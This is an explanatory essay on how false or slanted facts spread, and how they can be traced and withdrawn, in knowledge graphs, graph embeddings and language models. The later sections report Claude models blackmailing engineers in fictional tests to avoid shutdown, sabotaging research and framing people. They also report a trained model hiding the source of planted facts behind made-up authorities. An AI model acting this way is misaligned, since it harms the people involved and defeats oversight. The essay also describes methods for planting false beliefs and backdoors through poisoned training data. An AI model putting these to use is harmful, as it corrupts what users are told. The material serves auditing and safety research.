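In a curated graph, "lawyers are dishonest" is a single statement that someone can read, question and delete. A language model that has learned the same prejudice contains no such statement, because training slightly adjusts billions of numbers for each piece of text. An auditor can compare the two by asking how a single false or slanted input spreads in each, how far it goes, and whether anyone can trace it or withdraw it.

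Learned models differ from a rule engine on all four points, and also from each other.

### From a skewed record to a prediction

Graph embeddings are a halfway case. Their training data is a graph, often a curated one, but the software turns its entities and relations into vectors (lists of numbers) and guesses missing statements by doing arithmetic on them. In TransE, one of the methods that Kraft and Usbeck describe, the vectors for a statement (h, r, t) should satisfy

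h + r ≈ t

The vector for Ana plus the vector for "has occupation" should therefore come out close to the vector for "nurse".

Suppose that one number in each person's vector represents gender, with men at +1 and women at −1, and that 80% of the bankers in the graph are men. If training minimises the squared distance between the two sides, the model places the typical banker at the average, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If 80% of homekeepers are women, the typical homekeeper is at −0.6. For a man with no recorded occupation, "banker" is 0.4 away and "homekeeper" is 1.6 away. For a woman it's the other way round. All else being equal, the model ranks "banker" first for every such man and "homekeeper" first for every such woman, although one banker in five is a woman. (Real embeddings use many more numbers, and training also pushes the vectors away from false statements.)

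*Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of such bias. It found that embeddings of Wikidata and Freebase, an older graph, encoded men as more likely to be bankers and women as more likely to be homekeepers. The embeddings encoded similar biases about professions for religion, ethnicity and nationality.

Their measure shifts a person's vector slightly towards "male" and records how much each occupation's score changes. Repeating this for everyone in the graph gives each occupation a bias score, which the auditor can use to rank the occupations. *Diversity matters* (2023) also applies this measure to Wikidata.

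The ranking is more informative than the scores. In the example above, suppose the score is minus the squared distance and the shift is 0.1. The score for "banker" then rises by 0.24 more than the score for "homekeeper" for every person. If half the people in the graph are men, the average change is +0.11 for "banker" and −0.13 for "homekeeper". But if 78% are men, as among the people in Wikidata recorded as male or female, the average changes are about zero and −0.24. "Banker" now looks neutral because the share of men in the whole graph is close to the share among bankers, which is still 80%.

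A single wrong statement has little effect on a large occupation here. If the graph has 1,000 bankers and an editor wrongly adds Carla, the average for bankers moves only from 0.6 to 0.598. The embedding may still misplace Carla, but the mistake won't noticeably affect other bankers. In an occupation with only two recorded members, both men, one wrongly added woman moves the average from 1 to 0.33.

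This also makes the skew hard to trace. No single statement caused the prediction that a woman keeps house, and every statement behind it may be true. Deleting one male banker from the graph changes the average by 0.0004. An auditor can find the pattern by counting bankers, but has no single faulty statement to retract, unlike in the case of "gene" in Wikidata.

### Taking gender out of the vectors

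In 2020, the same four researchers published a way to train embeddings without this bias. While the main program learns to predict statements, a second one predicts each person's gender from their vector, and training penalises vectors that make this prediction accurate. Gender can then be added back for predictions that need it, such as who is eligible for a women's football team. The resulting embeddings predicted missing statements almost as accurately as ordinary ones, and training took only slightly longer.

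This is better than deleting only the gender number, because a graph also records first names, schools and sports teams, which can reveal gender indirectly. The second program can penalise only the clues it learns to use. A more powerful program might still recover gender from vectors where this one can't.

Another advantage of the method is that it leaves the graph's statements unchanged. Editors don't have to remove true records of male bankers to stop the software from predicting that a woman isn't a banker. But the correction applies only to the corrected vectors, so anyone who trains ordinary embeddings on the same graph will get the bias back.

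### Outvoting and amplification

Learned models can cope with isolated errors because they combine many examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model accepts whatever most of its sources assert. If nine independent sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases, while a curated graph that relies on one of those sources is wrong once in ten.

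The same mechanism makes a common prejudice worse. If 60% of writers share a stereotype, there is a 73% chance that most of a random group of nine will express it, and a 98% chance for a group of 101. More data from the same population therefore makes the model repeat stereotypes about lawyers more consistently, even as it becomes more reliable about birthplaces.

Language models seem to settle conflicting claims partly by how often each appears, though they don't literally take a vote. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work that suggests this frequency effect. The same work suggested that models favour trustworthy-looking sources, but when Slocum and colleagues changed how credible their documents looked, it made little difference.

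Amplification is a particular risk when software fills gaps in a graph. Suppose the graph records the gender of 1,000 bankers, 800 of them men, and lacks it for another 1,000. If the software always picks the more likely answer, it will label the second 1,000 as men. Men then make up 90% of the bankers, and an embedding trained on the enlarged graph will place the typical banker at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

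The software could avoid this by choosing "male" at random 80% of the time. But if the second group is also 80% male, random choices would be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for always guessing "male". A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the method that labels every woman as male. The best choice is to leave the gender blank until somebody finds a source.

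Kraft and Usbeck conclude from the studies they reviewed that embeddings reproduce the social biases of graphs or amplify them further.

### Planting a false fact in a language model

To find out how far a false belief spreads in a language model, researchers can plant one. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They compared three methods:

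- **Prompting.** The instructions given to the model try to convince it of the false fact.
- **Direct editing.** Software changes the numbers in the model that link a subject to a fact, for example cake baking to its temperature.
- **Synthetic documents.** Another model writes 40,000 varied texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the false fact is true. The first model then trains on them, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

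They then asked the model about consequences of the fact without mentioning the fact itself. For the cakes, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. After training on synthetic documents, the model usually gave answers that fitted the false fact. The false fact that gravity follows an inverse cube law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

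Direct editing worked poorly. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but not the rest, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. The test was demanding, because the researchers were implanting whole stories with methods suited to short facts. Unlike truth maintenance in a graph, a direct edit to a language model can leave the old conclusions in place beside the new fact.

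False facts from prompts did spread to related answers, but the model often dropped them when another model argued against them. False facts from synthetic documents usually persisted through such a debate, and also after a warning that the model had just been trained on something false. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, though this was tested on only six facts and with reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens (mostly short words or parts of words). An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to find its own planted errors by reasoning for longer.

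The spread was still patchier than in a rule engine. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Egregiously false claims were generally the least robust, because they conflict with so much else the model has learned.

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on many paraphrases of one text answered direct questions about a fact roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on indirect questions about its consequences. Although they tested factual claims, not prejudices, a prejudice that appears in novels, news reports and jokes may also spread further than one repeated in the same words.

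### Consequences in one direction only

A language model can fail to make a logical inference when the wording changes. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" couldn't then name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. In a graph, the same fact is one triple, and a query can follow it in either direction.

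The models could reverse a statement if it was in the prompt, so the problem was in what they learned from training. Later researchers reduced it by also training on reversed text, and the 2023 results are a poor guide to current models. The results still matter for auditing, because a question in one direction can miss an error that appears in the other. To find out whether a model links lawyers with dishonesty, an auditor should ask both what lawyers are like and which professions are dishonest.

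### Damage beyond the subject

Training on a false fact can affect answers that have nothing to do with it. Slocum and colleagues found that simple versions of their method made models bring up the planted fact in conversations only distantly related to it. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this considerably.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the damage.

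Sutradhar and Roger wanted a more efficient way to plant facts in a model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, where each document began with a tag stating its fact. The model learned to treat whatever was in the tag as true, including facts it had never seen in training. When asked simple questions about new facts in the tag, it answered as if they were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

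Such a fact is easy to withdraw by deleting it from the prompt, but the training makes it harder to trace. The original model almost always cited the source of a false fact it used. The trained model did so less often, and its answers sometimes included made-up supporting authorities or described the true fact as outdated. A further round of training, which rewarded answers that used the fact without citing the tag, made the model cite the source even less.

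### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to plant a fact, and more for the least plausible ones. Even 40,000 documents cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. An attacker would find it harder to get the documents into a developer's training data.

Some attacks need far fewer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden responses that a model gives only when it sees a trigger. Their trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on between 6 and 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest dataset was about 40 times larger than the smallest.

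This seems to contradict the idea that correct data outweighs errors in learned models. The likely explanation is that the clean data contains no counterexamples to a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, adding billions of ordinary pages doesn't show the model the right response to it. By contrast, thousands of recipes contradict a false claim about cake temperatures.

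The number of documents needed to teach a model a slanted assertion probably depends on how much else has been written about the subject. A few hundred could be enough to give a model a false impression of an obscure person or a small ethnic group, while a new prejudice about lawyers would compete with a great deal of existing text. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. They studied models that produce gibberish after a trigger, which is very different from expressing a prejudiced opinion. But if it is true, the groups that curated graphs cover worst are also the least protected in learned models, because there is less other text to outweigh the slanted documents.

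### Slant that survives later training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Bias from pretraining can resurface after the later training, as may have happened in COMeT.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models are a clearer example, though of a different kind of behaviour. In fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened largely because later training, which consisted mostly of chats, didn't cover situations where the model acts by itself using software tools. The model therefore fell back on patterns from pretraining, which probably came partly from science fiction about badly behaved AI.

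Two findings support this. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test wasn't named Claude, which suggests its later training was tied to that character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. By analogy, a model that gives balanced answers about lawyers in a chat might still use the stereotype when it ranks witnesses for an insurance company.

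Later training can also introduce problems far beyond its subject. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many others. The researchers linked this to an internal feature, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a "misaligned persona". This feature explains how the bad behaviour spread, but it doesn't show which training example led to a particular answer.

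A faulty program recorded in a knowledge graph would not lead a rule engine to give harmful advice on another subject, because no statement connects the two. Auditors can calculate how far an error reaches in a graph only because such connections are explicit. For a language model, nobody can list in advance what a set of training examples will affect.

The effect also depends on what the model learned earlier. In a toy experiment at Anthropic, researchers taught one model principles favouring affordable products and another model principles favouring American ones. Either set of principles could explain the same preferences about cheese. The researchers then trained both models on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first model came to favour affordability more generally and the second came to favour America, so an auditor couldn't have predicted the difference from the chats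 alone.

### How far a correction carries

To remove a slant from a language model through further training, developers need the correction to reach everything the slant has affected. Kutasov and colleagues show that how far a correction reaches depends on how it is taught. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes.

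| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |

Training on another dataset produced the same improvement as training on the largest set, using 1/28 as much text. In it, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. These conversations are much less like the tests, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma, so the improvement is less likely to come from learning the test. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour.

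Training on situations similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Its low blackmail rate was therefore a poor measure of its general behaviour.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who show, mostly on older models, that some methods carry over to some very different tests, but do not show that such training usually does. A 2026 paper from OpenAI also warns that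 models that appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be reliably aligned in real use.

Neither group tested social prejudice. But if corrections to prejudice work the same way, a model trained to reject the sentence "lawyers are dishonest" would pass a test of similar sentences and could still give lawyers' testimony less weight. Teaching it why a few cases don't justify a conclusion about a whole profession might generalize better. An auditor should test the model on tasks very different from the training examples.

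### What a proof adds

Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc is more trustworthy than a language model because it gives step-by-step arguments for its conclusions. Suppose both systems advise against calling Carla as a witness. Cyc's argument would list three premises: Carla is a lawyer, lawyers are dishonest, and dishonest people make poor witnesses. An auditor can check those three and ignore the other 25 million assertions in Cyc. Deleting the premise that lawyers are dishonest also removes the same conclusion about every other lawyer, unless that conclusion has another justification.

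A language model can also write out its reasons, but these aren't a record of how it produced the answer. The model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment cited made-up authorities instead of the tag that had supplied the fact. Lindsey adds that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

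Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity to tell planted false facts from true ones. The classifiers caught most of the planted facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So the method worked worst on the most plausible falsehoods, which people are also least likely to notice.

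The claim holds up well for tracing and withdrawal. It is much weaker for recognising slant, because the proof doesn't mark the second premise as a prejudice, and its clear steps may make the argument more convincing to an auditor who shares that prejudice.

Lenat and Marcus suggest that logic and language models could check each other. They would be suspicious of a language model's prediction if no logical argument supports it, and of a logical conclusion if people have hardly ever written anything like it. This should catch many isolated errors, such as the conclusion that the United Nations is a gas. But a stereotype in the graph passes both checks, because a logical argument supports it and people have written it many times.

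They also propose using Cyc to generate millions or billions of default-true statements as training data for language models, and perhaps to remove text that Cyc infers to be false. This could teach models things that people rarely write down, such as that cats can breathe. But if Cyc contained "lawyers are dishonest" and a list of 2,000 lawyers, it could generate 2,000 consistent statements from that one assertion. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and clear repetition made models adopt planted facts. Once a model has learned the statements, deleting the original assertion from Cyc doesn't correct the model, and the model doesn't have the proofs that would have revealed the statements' common origin.

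A proof also doesn't make its premises true. If an editor enters a false birthplace for a famous person, the graph will give that birthplace to everyone who asks, with a valid proof, while a language model that has read hundreds of correct biographies will probably get it right. The graph has the advantage when a prejudice is widespread, because a language model learns the prejudice from what people have written, while an ontologist can decide not to enter it. That protection depends on the ontologist's judgement and fails if the ontologist shares the prejudice.

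Lenat and Marcus offer no measured comparison of how often Cyc and language models are wrong or prejudiced. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that explicit proofs make a known error much easier to correct. The four questions give different answers for each kind of system:

| | Rules over a curated graph | Graph embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does one false or slanted input spread? | Rules apply it in full wherever no exception or stronger argument blocks it | It usually has little effect alone, but a repeated pattern becomes a prediction | Other text may outvote it, but many consistent documents can plant a belief and a few hundred can plant a backdoor |
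| How far does it get? | As far as its reach, which software can often calculate | To entities with similar vectors, even where no rule connects them | Sometimes only to one wording, sometimes to unrelated behaviour |
| Can an auditor trace it? | Yes, if the software keeps justifications, but a person has to recognise slant | The auditor can find the pattern in the graph, but often no single statement is to blame | Seldom to a particular document, and the model's stated reasons may be wrong |
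| Can an auditor withdraw it? | Yes, with the conclusions that depended on it, but not from outside copies | By correcting the graph and retraining, or by training vectors that hide the attribute | Easily from a prompt, but what it learned in training needs retraining or a correction that may not carry far |
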